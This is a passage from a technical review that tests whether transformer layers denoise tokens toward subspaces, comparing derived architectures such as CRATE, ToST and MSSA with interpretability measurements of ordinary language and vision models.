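| ToST's attention | 61.2% | 68.5% |

ToST outperformed CRATE in earlier comparisons, but here its attention is more than 3 points worse than CRATE's. ToST's advantage therefore seems to come from the other parts of its network. This weakens Liu and colleagues' argument that ToST does better because it tracks which subspace each token belongs to.

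Accuracy was slightly higher at both sizes without the contraction step, which is meant to compress the tokens in Wen and colleagues' method. The differences are small enough to be chance, but they are no evidence that compression makes this attention work. Wen and colleagues also made the sign of each step size learnable, so a layer can push tokens apart instead of compressing them if that helps.

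A model with 6.7 million parameters using Wen and colleagues' full method reached 71.4% accuracy on ImageNet, close to the 72.4% of a standard transformer with 22.1 million. The MSSA version did slightly better. All of these models used convolutional layers to turn image patches into tokens, whereas CRATE used a simpler linear layer, so the convolutional layers may account for much of the efficiency. Wen and colleagues left out language tasks because they doubted that a union of subspaces suits every kind of data.

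The separately learned membership weights that Liu and colleagues added to ToST also reduced peak memory use by 21% and slightly raised accuracy on ImageNet and five smaller image datasets. They attribute the improvement partly to switching off heads whose subspaces don't suit the image. But switching heads off completely seems to matter little. In a small test on CIFAR-10, their method for doing so reached 61.3% accuracy, compared with 60.9% for a sigmoid, which only reduces a head's contribution.

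*Structured Token Statistics Transformer* (2026) addresses a different weakness of ToST, which measures each direction separately and so misses correlations between directions. Suppose two coordinates each have variance 1 and are always equal. With the precision set so that variances enter the formula unscaled, ToST's estimate of the coding rate is $\frac{1}{2}(\log 2 + \log 2) = 0.69$, but the true rate is $\frac{1}{2}\log 3 = 0.55$, because the data vary along only one direction. The new network measures small groups of coordinates jointly, which gives a better estimate. In single runs with pairs of coordinates, CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 86.4% to 86.8%, and perplexity on the WikiText-2 dataset fell from 326 to 319, but training took longer. A perplexity above 300 is very high, so the language result is weak evidence about useful models.

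*PRISM* (2026) gives noise its own subspaces. Its layers have one set of heads for signal and another for noise, and are designed to separate the two. The paper acknowledges that this division may not apply directly to language, so it reinterprets the signal subspaces as semantic, carrying long-range dependencies, and the noise subspaces as syntactic, carrying local constraints and repetition. Under this reading, attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention but carry little information, count as noise. But a language model needs syntax to predict the next word, so calling syntax noise only makes sense if the model has already used it and no longer needs it.

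### Scale, and what the results imply for ordinary transformers

The largest of these networks is CRATE-α-Huge, with about 527 million parameters. Yang and colleagues trained it to match images with text. Without training on ImageNet's labels, it classified 72.3% of ImageNet images correctly, which was 2.5 points more than the next smaller model. Standard vision transformers have reached 22 billion parameters, about 40 times as many. The largest attention-only model that Wang and colleagues trained has 182 million parameters.

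These results support the design claim up to a few hundred million parameters, at least for images. Networks derived from the compression objective can work well, especially if they have something like a feed-forward layer. But the best versions depend on changes that the derivations don't include. Training became much faster when Yu and colleagues replaced CRATE's derived output bases with a free matrix, and accuracy rose when Yang and colleagues gave the sparse-coding step a second dictionary. Wen and colleagues also use a free output matrix, and say that it compromises the theory but is crucial for accuracy.

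The language models allow a more direct test of the explanatory claim. If ordinary attention works mainly because it denoises tokens toward subspaces, then restricting it to the form derived for that purpose should lower performance only slightly. But the MSSA model scored 29% on LAMBADA with 182 million parameters, while the model with ordinary attention scored 38% with 122 million. Ordinary attention evidently does something useful that MSSA can't do as well. This advantage could still come from a more flexible kind of denoising, as Wang and colleagues suggest, but the evidence for that has to come from measurements inside ordinary models.

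Even for the AoT, Wang and colleagues measured the signal-to-noise ratio only in their simulation, not in their trained networks. A trained AoT might therefore classify images or predict text without denoising its tokens.

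## Tests on ordinary trained transformers

Researchers could measure the SNR of real tokens at each layer of a trained model to check whether an attention-only network that predicts text also denoises its tokens, and whether an ordinary transformer does so without being designed to. They would need to choose the measurement carefully, because several simple versions would show denoising in a network that does none.

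### A direct test

The test needs a trained model, a large collection of text, and subspaces fitted to different tokens from the ones it measures:

1. Split the texts into two halves, run the model on both, and record every token's representation after each layer. Leave out the first token of each text. For the rest, subtract the layer's mean and rescale every token to the same length.
2. Choose a reference layer and fit subspaces to the first half. A simple method starts from random subspaces, assigns each token to the one with its longest projection, refits each subspace to its tokens, and repeats until the assignments settle.
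3. Assign each token of the second half to a subspace at the reference layer, and keep that assignment at every other layer.
4. Compute the SNR of the second half at every layer, using the same bases throughout. Also record how much the tokens of a group vary within their subspace, which the SNR ignores.
5. Repeat everything with an untrained copy of the model, with shuffled text, and with random subspaces of the same size.
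6. Repeat with early, middle and late reference layers.

If the descriptive claim is true, the SNR should rise over most layers of the trained model, and tokens in the same group should stay distinct. The controls should show a much smaller rise. The untrained copy isolates the effect of the architecture, and shuffling keeps the words but destroys most of the context. Random subspaces would show any change that affects all directions alike.

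Fitting the subspace and measuring the SNR on the same tokens would guarantee a good result, even on pure noise. For example, 100 tokens of pure noise in 1,024 dimensions span at most 100 directions. The best-fitting 64-dimensional subspace takes the strongest 64, so it contains at least 64% of the tokens' squared length, which gives an SNR of at least 1.3. New noise has only about 6% of its squared length in the same subspace, for an SNR of 0.26.

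Testing on held-out tokens doesn't remove the bias toward the reference layer, where the subspaces fit best. A layer might also move tokens from one set of subspaces to another, which would look like denoising if the reference layer came later. One solution is to measure each layer's effect on the SNR with two sets of bases, one fitted to the layer's input and one to its output. A layer that denoises should raise the SNR under both, while one that only moves tokens to new subspaces should raise it under the output bases and lower it under the input bases.

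A few very long token vectors can also dominate the SNR. Suppose 1,000 tokens have an SNR of 1, and one token that is 1,000 times as long has an SNR of 10. Wang and colleagues' formula adds up squared lengths before dividing, so the whole group gets an SNR of about 9.8. Rescaling the tokens prevents this. If all tokens grow by the same factor with depth, the SNR stays the same, but many of the measures researchers have used on ordinary models change.

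Wang and colleagues measured the SNR only on simulated tokens. The closest studies of ordinary models measure other quantities, such as compression, entropy and dimension.

### Compression and sparsity in vision transformers

In an appendix to their longer paper, Yu and colleagues compared CRATE with standard vision transformers (ViTs) trained by others. They measured the rate within the subspaces, $R^c$, after each attention step, and the share of nonzero entries after each feed-forward layer. Both quantities fall with depth in CRATE. Yu and colleagues concluded that the ordinary ViT does not optimise sparse rate reduction.

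This counts against their own suggestion that ordinary transformers can be viewed as optimising that objective layer by layer.

The result is weaker evidence against denoising because $R^c$ can rise when tokens get longer, even while their SNR improves. The appendix also doesn't specify which subspaces were used for the ViT, whose heads have separate query, key and value matrices. Token length can affect the sparsity measurements too. Ordinary feed-forward layers rarely produce exact zeros, so Yu and colleagues also counted entries smaller than 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and these counts fall if the tokens get longer.

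### Compression valleys in language models

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, used a measure that ignores the overall length of the tokens. Matrix-based entropy describes how evenly the tokens of a text spread over their principal directions:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the tokens' total squared length that lies along direction $i$. Tokens on a single line have an entropy of zero, and tokens spread evenly over 64 directions have an entropy of 6 bits.

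In the language model Pythia-410M, entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers and then recovered. The dip was deeper in larger Pythia models, up to a billion parameters, and deepened during training. In BERT, which reads text in both directions, entropy stayed high in all layers. In Mamba, a language model without attention, entropy varied less across layers. Skean and colleagues interpret the dip as a bottleneck in which the model discards noise and keeps what matters.

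A single token seems to cause most of the drop in entropy. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured entropy, attention and the length of token vectors in six language models, including Pythia-410M. In the early layers, the first token's vector becomes 1,000 to 10,000 times as long. Entropy falls at the same layers, and the changes in length and entropy have a correlation of about −0.9.

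They also proved that one very long token must lower the entropy. If its squared length is $M$, the squared components of all the tokens along the set's strongest direction add up to at least $M$. For example, 1,000 perpendicular tokens of equal length have an entropy of about 10 bits. Making one of them 1,000 times as long lowers the entropy to about 0.02 bits, even though the other 999 are unchanged.

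Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the cause by removing what the first feed-forward layer of LLaMA3 8B adds to the opening token. The token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. Other models gave similar results, though some needed the same change at several layers.

The valley is therefore poor evidence for denoising, because it gives almost no information about where the other tokens went. The long token also complicates two other findings by Skean and colleagues. They found that most of the drop appears only after a layer adds its output to the residual stream, and they suggest that skip connections filter out noise. But the residual stream also contains the long token, so its entropy would be low even if nothing were filtered. They also found that random input tokens raise the entropy mainly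 in early layers. Later layers may seem less sensitive to the randomness only because one token dominates the measurement there.

The long token also acts as an attention sink for many heads in the middle layers, and this effect might help a denoiser. The token's value vector is close to zero, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. In Wang and colleagues' theorem, a threshold turns off the heads for the wrong subspaces, and a sink could do the same in an ordinary transformer. This would be harder in an MSSA head, which uses the same vector as key and value. But nobody has shown that heads attend to the sink when a token belongs to another subspace. The sinks may instead just stop tokens from mixing too much, as Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues think.

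### Dimension and the shift toward prediction

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, reduced the influence of long tokens by rescaling every token to the same length. They measured the participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the squared size of the data along direction $i$. It equals 64 if 64 directions are equally strong and the rest are empty.

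Haim and McNamee ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages that end in a full stop through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The dimension of the final full stops' representations rose and fell in the early layers, then stayed roughly stable. Tokens a few places earlier, which differ from passage to passage, had broader curves, often with several peaks. Ordered text tended to fill more dimensions than shuffled text, and untrained models had different curves. They also cite earlier studies that found a peak in dimension in the early to middle layers.

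Some of the expansion is unavoidable. All full stops enter these models as the same vector, so the dimension of their representations can only increase once attention adds context. The later fall in dimension and the difference between ordered and shuffled text are more informative.

Steady denoising predicts no expansion. Under Definition 1, with equal groups in five perpendicular subspaces of 64 dimensions, the tokens vary equally in all 320 directions at any noise level, so the participation ratio stays at 320. Under CRATE's noise model, with $\sigma = 0.2$ in 1,024 dimensions, the ratio starts at about 563 and falls to 320 as the noise disappears. If the ratio rises first, another process must be involved, most likely attention adding information from the context. Neither noise model includes signal added partway through the network.

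*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) also found an increase with depth, in this case in the entropy of Llama 3.2-1B's representations. It estimated the entropy at fixed positions in 262,144 texts, using small networks trained to encode the representations in binary. Within each layer, entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, which took more tokens in deeper layers. The paper concludes that successive layers inject information from the context. Noise has entropy too, so the measure doesn't show how much of the increase is signal, but the increase is evidence against the idea that layers mainly compress.

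The kind of information the models represent also changes with depth. Haim and McNamee gave the models calendar problems such as "Two months from May is" and tried to change the answers by adding vectors to the representations. Shifting the starting month toward another month worked mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, while shifting the last token toward a different answer worked mainly in the final third.

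This makes the choice of reference layer even more important. Subspaces fitted to the last token in the final layer would mostly represent possible answers. Information about the starting month would then count as noise in the earlier layers, although the model needs it to compute the answer. The SNR would rise as the model replaced information about the question with information about the answer. That process is computation, and if it also counted as denoising, almost any successful network would qualify as a denoiser.

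Tests of how useful each layer is show a similar shift. Skean and colleagues tested each layer's representations on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. The best layer was often near the middle, and it beat the last layer by 2% to 16% on average. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models, although next-word prediction kept improving up to the last layer. If the last layers denoise at all, they seem to do so in a way that helps predict the next word but loses some of the meaning of the text as a whole.

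Image models fit the account better. Skean and colleagues found that classification accuracy rose through to the last layer in four standard kinds of vision transformer. The exception was AIM, which predicts image patches one after another, as a language model predicts words. It had an entropy valley, and its middle layers worked best. This suggests that the training objective matters more than whether the data are words or pictures. A classifier or image encoder may have the same target at every layer, whereas a language model has to turn a representation of the current text into a prediction of what comes next.

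### Updates that depend on one token at a time

Under Theorem 1, a layer multiplies each token of group $k$ by the matrix $I + \eta\tau\, U_k U_k^\top$, so we can predict a token's next representation from its current one. In *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, Yoo (2026) tested how well such predictions work in Pythia, DistilGPT2 and Mamba. For each token, Yoo found others with similar representations, fitted a simple map from one layer to the next, and compared the map's prediction with the real update.

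The predicted and real updates pointed in almost the same direction. This fits the theorem, but it could have other causes. A feed-forward layer also treats every token separately, and Mamba shows the same pattern without attention. The fitted map can also capture part of attention's effect if similar tokens tend to receive similar information from their contexts. The predictions weren't especially accurate either, with linear maps averaging a relative error of 0.41 in one comparison.

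Yoo then replaced a layer's real output with the prediction and measured how much the model's final predictions changed. Larger errors tended to produce larger changes, with an average rank correlation from 0.32 in DistilGPT2 to 0.91 in Pythia-70M, where 1 would mean that the two orders match exactly. Yoo concludes that the most important computation lies in the part of the update that the simple maps miss. If so, a step like the one in Theorem 1 would be the less important part. But a worse approximation of a layer should do more damage in almost any network, so the correlation is only modest evidence for Yoo's conclusion.

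### Adding noise to the residual stream

Interventions can test denoising more directly. Researchers add a disturbance at an early layer and check whether the later layers shrink it.

*Activation plateaus and sensitive directions* (Heimersheim, 2024) rotated the last token's representation in a random direction near the start of GPT-2 Small, keeping its length fixed. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, where the added component is 84% as long as what remains of the original. When the rotation started from a random vector with realistic statistics, the predictions changed immediately. Real representations therefore seem to sit on plateaus, where even a large disturbance has little effect.

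Heimersheim suggests that this is error correction. Features in superposition interfere slightly, and the network needs to suppress the interference before it builds up. A random disturbance would spread thinly over thousands of features and stay below the threshold for each. Heimersheim also warns that the explanation may be trivial, and that GPT-2 may just behave strangely on vectors unlike any it normally produces.

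A follow-up, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial representations by adding up features from a sparse autoencoder. When these were perturbed, GPT-2 responded much as it does when real representations are perturbed, provided the features matched those in real representations in number and in similarity to one another. This supports the view that a token is a sum of several features, which Definition 1 doesn't allow.

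Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, replaced the last token's representation after the first layer with a mixture of the representations from two texts, and gradually shifted the mixture from one to the other. They used OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In one pair, both texts began "The house at the end of the street was", but one ended in "very" and the other in "in". For pairs with dissimilar endings like these, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For similar endings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate.

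Randomly initialised models had nearly straight curves. The jumps got sharper with training. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated texts, they were also sharper in larger models. Similar results appeared in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama, but not in Gemma. Most of these models therefore learn to produce plateaus.

An ideal subspace denoiser would produce the same pattern. Suppose two tokens lie on perpendicular lines, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a noise variance of 0.05. A mixture 30% of the way from the first to the second is at (0.7, 0.3). The ideal step from the derivation of attention gives the first line a weight of 0.98 and returns about (0.69, 0.005). Rescaled to length one, this is less than 1% of the way to the second token. The output jumps at the midpoint, where both lines get equal weight. If both tokens lie in the same subspace, the step preserves the mixture, so the output changes steadily.

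Other mechanisms would also produce plateaus. If tokens moved toward points instead of subspaces, mixtures would still jump when they crossed from one cluster to the next. A network that only selects between two likely next words would also change its output suddenly near the boundary.

### Robustness and movement toward subspaces

A stable output doesn't show that the model removed the noise. The noise might remain in the residual stream, much as it does in Theorem 1, without affecting the output because the later layers' weights don't act on the directions it occupies. Researchers have to track the noise through the layers to find out whether it was removed.

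*Activation plateaus*, a post from a 2025 research fellowship, did this in GPT-2 Large. It reports that each layer pulled the mixtures closer to one of the two original representations and sharpened the boundary. The effect depended mainly on how many layers the mixtures passed through, though earlier layers contributed more. This is good evidence that many layers contribute to the effect, as the account requires.

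However, the plateaus depended more on the feed-forward layers than on attention. Fixing every attention output at its average over the mixtures changed the curves only a little, but fixing the feed-forward outputs instead removed the plateaus. A version of the model without layer normalisation still had plateaus. Wang and colleagues hold that attention does the denoising and that feed-forward layers add little. The experiment suggests the opposite for the kind of noise suppression that plateaus measure, though it covered one model and a small number of examples, and the mixtures changed only the last token. Running it on an attention-only transformer would show whether plateaus can form without feed-forward layers.

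Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, injected concepts instead of mixtures. They added a vector for a concept such as "Dust" to one of ten sentences, then asked Llama 3.1 8B which sentence it was in. With injections at layer 2, the model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. With injections beyond layer 8, it could no longer identify the sentence. They attribute this partly to recovery in the residual stream, where later layers weaken the injected vector before the model has used it.

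This is closer than a random disturbance to the noise in Definition 1, because the unwanted component lies in a direction that normally has meaning. If later layers cancel it, they are removing something that doesn't fit the context. The measure of recovery matters, though, because if a token grows from length 10 to length 100 while the injected vector keeps its length, the vector's share of the token falls tenfold even though no layer has removed any of it.

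Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, calculated how each component of a language model responds to a tiny change in its input. Their results suggest that attention and feed-forward layers amplify such changes, while normalisation and skip connections counteract this. When the model generated text from slightly different starting points, the runs stayed close for a while and then separated in sudden jumps.

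This means later layers can't shrink noise for every component and every input, but it doesn't necessarily conflict with plateaus. *Activation plateaus* reports that the feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large were most sensitive at the plateau boundaries and much less sensitive elsewhere. A network could therefore suppress disturbances that stay inside a plateau and amplify those that reach the edge. Jaca and colleagues also cite a study of large models in which disturbances concentrate in fewer directions with depth. That would fit denoising toward subspaces if those directions turned out to be the meaningful ones.

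A better experiment would add two disturbances of equal length, one inside the token's own subspace and one perpendicular to it. Movement toward the subspace should shrink the perpendicular disturbance relative to the other, whereas general robustness or movement toward a point would shrink both. The subspaces would have to be estimated from other tokens, as in the direct test.

Heimersheim ran a similar test comparing random directions with directions toward other real representations. Predictions changed with smaller movements toward real representations, which suggested that the model is more robust to meaningless changes than to meaningful ones. In a later note, Heimersheim was less confident in this result because differences in the baseline might explain much of it. The general finding of plateaus still holds, but this comparison was the part most relevant to subspaces.

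### Training the layers as denoisers

If a layer's job is to denoise, it should be possible to train layers for that job directly. *DiffusionBlocks* (Shing, Koyama and Akiba, 2025) divides transformers into blocks of several layers and trains each block separately. During training, a block receives the input and a noisy version of the target, such as the vector for an image's correct label, and learns to recover the clean target. Each block handles a different range of noise levels.

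To use the network, they start from pure noise and let the blocks clean it up in turn. If $D(z)$ is a block's estimate of the clean target, the step that lowers the noise level from $\sigma$ to $\sigma - \Delta\sigma$ is

$$z \;\leftarrow\; z + \frac{\Delta\sigma}{\sigma}\,\big(D(z) - z\big) .$$

For example, lowering the noise from 10 to 5 moves $z$ halfway to the estimate. (The paper prints the difference with the opposite sign, which would move $z$ away from the estimate and is presumably a mistake.) The update has the same form as a skip connection.

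Transformers trained in blocks worked about as well as those trained in the usual way. A 12-layer vision transformer trained in three blocks reached 59.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 60.3% for ordinary training. A 12-layer language model trained in four blocks did better than the ordinary version on one collection of text, and slightly worse on another by two of three measures. The researchers judged the language models by the quality of the text they generated, because the usual prediction loss is hard to compute for this method.

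This experiment strongly supports a broad version of the design claim, which is that blocks of standard transformer layers can usefully act as a sequence of denoisers, even when no block receives a training signal from later blocks. It supports subspace denoising less strongly, because the noise goes in every direction and nothing requires the targets to lie near subspaces. The blocks contain ordinary attention and feed-forward layers, and the experiment doesn't show which part removes the noise.

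*DiffusionBlocks* also leaves open whether the layers of ordinary transformers work as denoising steps. An ordinary language model starts from the vector of the current word and turns it into a prediction of the next one, whereas a block in *DiffusionBlocks* starts from a corrupted copy of the answer and receives the context separately. Shing and colleagues trained all their networks from scratch, and propose converting pretrained models by fine-tuning as future work. If small changes to the weights were enough for this conversion, that would suggest that ordinary layers already work somewhat like denoising steps.

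## What the account would change in reading internal representations

If ordinary transformers denoised their tokens toward subspaces, researchers who study a model's internal representations would have reason to search for subspaces instead of single directions, expect to read concepts most easily in late layers, match each attention head with one subspace, and ignore whatever lies outside the subspaces. Searching for subspaces looks useful whether or not the account is true. Ignoring the rest of a representation is riskier, because a safety monitor could miss information that the model uses.

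### Directions and subspaces

Sparse autoencoders usually give each feature a single direction, which works badly for a feature with several dimensions. Suppose a feature is a circle in a plane, as the days of the week roughly are, and the autoencoder can use only one direction per point. It then needs 16 lines through the centre to keep the error below 10% of the circle's radius, and 32 to keep it below 5%. If it can combine two directions per point, two are enough to reconstruct the circle perfectly.

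Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved a general version of this. If a feature has $d$ dimensions and the autoencoder may combine only $k < d$ directions at a time, the number of directions it needs grows at least as fast as

$$\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $t$ is the length of the feature's vector and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. A researcher would then find one concept scattered over many units, a problem known as feature splitting.

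A common training penalty, the sum of the coefficients' sizes, encourages splitting even when the autoencoder is allowed to combine enough directions to represent a point without it. For a point at (0.71, 0.71), the penalty is about 1.4 if the autoencoder combines the two axes, but only 1 if it uses a separate diagonal direction. Dalili and Mahdavi note that this argument doesn't cover autoencoders that keep only the largest coefficients.

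The paper's own autoencoder divides directions into groups of six and switches each group on or off as a whole. The paper compares it with three ordinary kinds of autoencoder on GPT-2 Small, giving each one 24,576 directions in total and a target of about 120 active at a time.

| Measure | Best ordinary autoencoder | Groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive performance kept | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Absorption of concept families (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
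| Identifying the member of a family | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy of written descriptions | 88.4% | 83.2% |

Absorption occurs when the main unit for a concept stays weak and other units represent the concept instead. The families include weekdays, colours and countries. The absorption test favours the groups because it treats six directions as one unit. The member test is fairer because the ordinary autoencoders could also use up to six directions. Shrinking the groups to two directions raised family absorption to 43.4%, so the extra dimensions matter. Groups are harder to describe in words, probably because one group can hold several related values.

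In Mistral 7B, removing the subspace of one group lowered the total probability of month names from 86% to 41% in prompts that call for a month. Removing control subspaces left that probability at 85% or more. The group matters, but it can't hold everything the model uses to predict a month.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, used a model of the data that is much closer to Definition 1. It divides the representations at a layer into regions, each a low-dimensional Gaussian, and describes a representation in region $k$ as

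$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon .$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the region's centre, $W_k$ spans a ten-dimensional subspace around it, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Between 1,000 and 32,000 such regions were fitted to layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

Definition 1 has no centres apart from the origin, but the centres turned out to be important. One test was to find the part of a representation that determines which continent Gemma assigns to a place. The centres alone scored 86%, the same as centres and subspaces together. In another test, the target was the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, and using only the centres lowered the score from 80% to 39%. Representations therefore hold information both in the choice of region and in the position within it.

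Shafran and colleagues judged 96% of their decomposition interpretable, measured by the length of its parts, compared with 29% for sparse autoencoders. The gap probably overstates the advantage, because each of their decompositions has only two main parts and the two methods were judged differently. People judged the within-region part by comparing neighbouring examples, while a language model judged the autoencoder features by checking existing descriptions against the context. The steering results are easier to compare. Moving Gemma's representations toward a region's centre steered its text about twice as well as adding autoencoder features, but prompting the model worked better than either.

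These studies support subspaces as a unit of analysis but not the rest of the account, because both methods examine one layer at a time and would work just as well in a model whose layers did not denoise.

### Reading concepts at different depths

Whether cleaner representations are easier to read depends on the method. Researchers often use probes, small classifiers trained to detect a property in a model's representations. Under Definition 1 with perpendicular subspaces, a linear probe for a token's position within its own subspace can ignore all the other directions, where the noise is. Under Theorem 1, the layers only stretch the signal, so the probe could do as well in the first layer as in the last.

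Detecting which subspace a token belongs to requires a slightly more complex probe but is also easy from the start. In the earlier example with $\delta = 0.5$, the squared length of a token's projection is about 64 for its own subspace, typically varying by only 11, and about 16 for each of the others, typically varying by only 3.

Methods that use the whole vector would benefit more. If two tokens have the same signal and independent noise, their cosine similarity is about

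$$\frac{\mathrm{SNR}^2}{1+\mathrm{SNR}^2},$$

which is 0.5 at an SNR of 1 and 0.86 at an SNR of 2.5. Clustering and searches for similar tokens should therefore improve with depth, as should probes trained on too few examples to learn which directions to ignore.

The logit lens also uses the whole vector. A language model multiplies its last layer's representations by a matrix to predict the next token, and the lens applies the same matrix to earlier layers. The post *interpreting GPT* introduced the method on GPT-2. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of the right general type, then better guesses, which were often close to the final prediction well before the last layer. In a text containing "model with 175 billion", the guess for what followed "175" was "million" before it settled on a comma in later layers.

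This pattern is consistent both with a signal emerging from noise and with the layers computing the answer gradually. The lens has the same bias as subspaces fitted to the last layer, because its matrix is trained on that layer's output. The post points out that a model could rotate its representations at every layer without losing any information, and the lens would stop working. Nonsense from the lens at an early layer may therefore mean only that the information is in different coordinates. The post suggests that skip connections and the usual penalty on large weights discourage such rotations.

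In one example, the text uses the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeats "when people say", so "plasma" should come next. GPT-2 predicts it correctly, but the logit lens shows the word only in the very last layers. The model must have kept enough information about the earlier "plasma" to copy it, in a form that the lens didn't reveal at the position of the prediction.

Probes and the logit lens work best at different depths. In the classification tests by Skean and colleagues, the middle layers were often best, whereas the logit lens tends to improve up to the last layer. If the later layers mainly removed noise, probes should work at least as well there as in the middle. Researchers should therefore choose a layer according to what they want to read, rather than look late as the account implies.

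### What an attention head corresponds to

In MSSA, a researcher could label a head by finding the tokens with the longest projections onto its subspace. The same label would describe the head's queries, keys and values, because all three are computed with the same matrix. An ordinary head could be labelled this way only if training made its query, key and value matrices similar.

*The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, 2025) measures the symmetry of the product $W^Q (W^K)^\top$, which determines the attention scores. The measure is 1 for a symmetric matrix, about 0 for a large random one, and −1 if swapping rows and columns reverses every sign. In MSSA the corresponding product is $U_k U_k^\top$, which is symmetric, so it would always score 1.

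| Model | Training task | Median symmetry across layers |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Fill in missing words | 0.51 |
| BEiT-base | Fill in missing image patches | 0.40 |
| GPT-2 | Predict the next token | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Predict the next token | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | Predict the next token | 0.00 |

Saponati and colleagues trace the difference to the training task. When a model fills in gaps using text on both sides, any two tokens can help predict each other, so training changes the matrix almost symmetrically. When a model predicts the next token, earlier tokens help predict later ones but never the reverse. Llama and Mistral rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text. This rotation isn't included in the measure, so their scores of zero may exaggerate the asymmetry. GPT-2 doesn't use the rotation, and its score is still far from 1.

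In *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?*, Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2026) trained language models with about 300 million parameters and forced some of the query, key and value matrices to be equal, to test how much separate matrices help. Perplexity rose by 3.1% with equal keys and values, by 4.9% with equal queries and keys, and by 25.4% with all three equal, as in MSSA. Judging by their parameter counts, these models also had a separately learned output matrix, so MSSA, which derives its output bases, is even more restricted.

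A single shared matrix worked much better in image models. It did no harm in small image classifiers, and on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, it reached 38.1% accuracy compared with 33.1% for three separate matrices, though each figure comes from one run. The direction of a relation probably matters less between image patches than between words. On toy tasks, the single matrix was as good as three at copying a list (99%) but much worse at reversing one (30% compared with 53%), which requires each position to get information from a different position.

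In the ordinary language models, the trained key and value matrices had a cosine similarity of 0.73. Queries were less similar to keys (0.42) and to values (0.31). So keys and values may share much of their space, as the account predicts, and less of it with queries. But cosine similarity can miss a shared subspace, because rotating a head's value coordinates changes its value matrix but not its output if the output matrix undoes the rotation. Comparing the subspaces directly would be a better test.

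A more basic difference is that an ordinary head can read from one subspace and write to another, while an MSSA head writes back to the subspace it read from. GPT-2 holds information about the current token and the previous token in different blocks, so some part of the network has to copy a token's identity from the first block to the second at the next position. An MSSA head could do this only by using a subspace tilted across both blocks, and it would then also write into the current-token block, interfering with what is already there.

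Ordinary heads may therefore need separate labels for what they look for, what they read and where they write. Huang and Hahn suggest using the weights to identify the subspaces each head reads from and writes to, then connecting these across layers into a circuit. The same circuit would apply to every input, whereas circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features vary with the input because different features activate. This approach doesn't assume that each head has just one subspace.

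### What the leftover contains

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ never matches the original representation $x$ exactly. If representations consisted of a few meaningful components and noise, the leftover $x - \hat{x}$ from a good autoencoder would be only noise, and one could safely discard it. This leftover is the closest equivalent to the noise in Definition 1 that researchers have studied in large models, but the two aren't the same, because the leftover depends on the autoencoder.

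In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined the part of an activation $x$ that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct, using Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear function of $x$ predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in this leftover, depending on the autoencoder. They take this as a sign that the autoencoders mostly fail to learn some large subspaces. However, predictability alone doesn't show that these subspaces are meaningful, because a linear projection would perfectly predict the leftover even if it were pure noise in directions perpendicular to the signal.

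The effect on the model's output is better evidence. Replacing representations in Gemma 2 9B with their reconstructions made the model's predictions worse. Adding back either the predictable or the unpredictable part of what the reconstructions missed undid some of the damage, roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the model evidently uses both.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark also cite an experiment by Wes Gurnee in which reconstructions did more damage than random changes of the same length. Heimersheim, Mendel and Lee later found that this gap disappeared when the random changes pointed along the difference between two real representations. The reconstruction error therefore affects the model more like real content than like random noise.

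Bigger autoencoders may not solve the problem. They had large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. In the middle layers, adding features while keeping the number active at once fixed left the unpredictable part of the error about the same size. An autoencoder trained on that part also learned less, and its features were harder to interpret, than one trained on the predictable part.

The best evidence for discarding part of a representation comes from *ScopeSAE* (2026), whose reconstructions predict the next token better than the original representations do. The paper splits what the reconstruction leaves out into a part relevant to the model's local prediction and a perpendicular part. Adding the perpendicular part back raised the loss by 0.33, which is about a 39% increase in perplexity. That part behaves like noise for next-token prediction, but it still changes the model's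 output, and it could help with a later token or in a rare case even though it hurts the next prediction on average.

The size of an autoencoder's reconstruction error is a poor guide to the importance of what it leaves out. In *ReSAE* (2026), autoencoders that explained less of the variance in Pythia-1.4B's activations preserved the model's predictions better when they replaced several layers at once. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six autoencoders at one site in Gemma 3 1B and found almost no correlation (−0.11 to 0.03) between reconstruction error and how well the effects of individual features predicted their joint effect on behaviour.

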